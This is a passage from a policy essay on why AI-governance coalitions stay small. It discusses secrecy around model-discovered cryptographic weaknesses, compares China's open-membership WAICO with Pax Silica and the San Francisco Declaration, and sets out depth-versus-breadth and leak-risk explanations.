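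Secrecy is tighter around the models' discoveries. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the American government first and are keeping the methods to themselves. The United States briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, as The Record reported that week in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

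The whole world received the warning, Britain received a briefing, and hardly anyone received the method. This is roughly what one would expect from the positional value of each. A warning is worth more when others have it too, because every network that moves to safer encryption protects the people who communicate with it. A method for breaking encryption is worth most to a state whose rivals lack it and have not yet switched to safer encryption.

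But the companies would have reason to hide the method even if no government cared about its standing, since criminals could use it too. Britain's briefing is also easy to explain without any concern for relative gains, because the two countries' intelligence agencies have worked together since the Second World War and British experts could help check the finding. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who favours careful disclosure, warned that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, the method's positional value will not last long.

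### China's open door

China has taken the opposite approach to membership. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and Xi Jinping launched it a year later. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared the organization's proposed design with 14 other international AI bodies and agreements, scoring each on how widely it admits members and on whether it stresses rights and safety or sovereignty and development.

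Any sovereign state could join WAICO, whatever its values or type of government, and the organisation would focus on helping poorer countries catch up in AI. No existing organisation combined those features. Western bodies mostly admit states that share certain values, while United Nations bodies are open to all but tie their work to human rights. Only China's own 2023 statement on AI governance took the same position as WAICO.

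The same paper, most of whose authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found the organisation far less developed than its rivals. It scored one out of five for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. A month before the launch, nobody had said who would fund it or make its decisions. It can admit everyone while it has nothing to ration.

Chinese state media present the contrast as a matter of principle. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses the Pax Silica signatories of "building an exclusive small circle" and predicts that excluding China will raise their costs and slow innovation. Self-interest would lead China to much the same policy. If the spread of a technology hurts the most powerful state most, as Kroenig found with nuclear weapons, then the second most powerful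 state gains standing by spreading it. China promotes models whose weights anyone can download, and each country that adopts one becomes less dependent on American companies.

China might behave differently if it were in the lead. WAICO offers open membership in a governance body, but members get no share of China's computing capacity and no say in how its companies train their next models.

### Other reasons for small clubs

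Across these cases, the groups that share the most are the smallest.

| Arrangement | Members | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of 1958 | 2 | Information about nuclear weapons, and later materials |
| Quebec Agreement, 1943 | 2, with Canada on the committee | Part of the work on the bomb |
| San Francisco Declaration, 2026 | 10 | Protection of sensitive technology |
| Pax Silica, 2026 | 26 countries and the EU | Plans for supply chains |
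| AI Opportunity Statement, 2026 | 35 | Broad aims for access to AI |
| WAICO | Open to any state | Still largely undefined |

Dilution would produce this pattern, but so would an ordinary trade-off between deep and broad cooperation. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) models a leading state that decides how much effort to demand from the others, knowing that some will stay out if it demands too much. States of different sizes then contribute repeatedly to a public good. The model does not assume that any state minds what the others gain.

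Suppose ten states would accept security rules of increasing strictness, the first up to level 1, the second up to level 2, and so on up to level 10. A declaration that requires level 2 could have nine members. A joint project to train AGI might require level 8, with guarded data centres, vetted staff and inspections, in which case only three states would join. The other seven would choose to stay out, even if the three were willing to admit them.

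In the model, a very large leading state forms a narrow coalition whose members contribute intensively, and builds institutions to hold it together. A smaller leading state settles for a broad coalition with shallow commitments. Stone and colleagues also found that participation generally rises as the leader declines, which contradicts an older theory that cooperation needs a dominant state. WAICO, led by the second-ranked AI power, appears to be broad and shallow. Pax Silica grew from seven members to 26 in a year, and the American lead in AI was shrinking for much of that time, but a year is too short to show that the model explains the growth.

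Guey and colleagues' scores offer a rough check on the trade-off. The four arrangements open to every state average 2 points out of 5 for organisational machinery, and the other 11 average 2.9. The two Chinese arrangements account for the whole difference, since the two United Nations ones score 3 each. The scores also don't measure depth, because a body can have a charter and a budget and still require little of its members.

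The need for secrecy limits the number of members more directly. If each member has a 5% chance of leaking a project's secrets, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 14% with three members, 37% with nine and 74% with 26. The wartime bomb project had only three members, yet Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to it with the British team, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Even incumbents who didn't care about relative gains among themselves would have good reason to keep such a project small.

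Cost usually favors a larger coalition, because each new member can pay part of it. But a leader that can afford the whole project alone may have less reason to admit others. The United States paid nearly all of the Manhattan Project's roughly $2 billion cost, so losing its partners in 1946 let it stop sharing secrets with them at almost no financial loss. If AGI pays for itself, the founders of a joint project would also have to choose whether to share secrets with partners whose money they don't need.

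Under most of these explanations, a state's payoff from joining would look the same to outsiders, but the founders would treat its application differently. If strict rules keep a project small, a state that accepts all the rules gets in. If the founders fear leaks, they would turn away even a friendly applicant with poor security, then admit it once its security improved. If they fear diluting their advantage, they could refuse a trustworthy applicant with excellent security, and they would object more strongly the more it stood to gain. The nearest case of such a refusal is Britain in 1946, but fear of leaks explains it at least as well, because a spy ring had recently been in the news.
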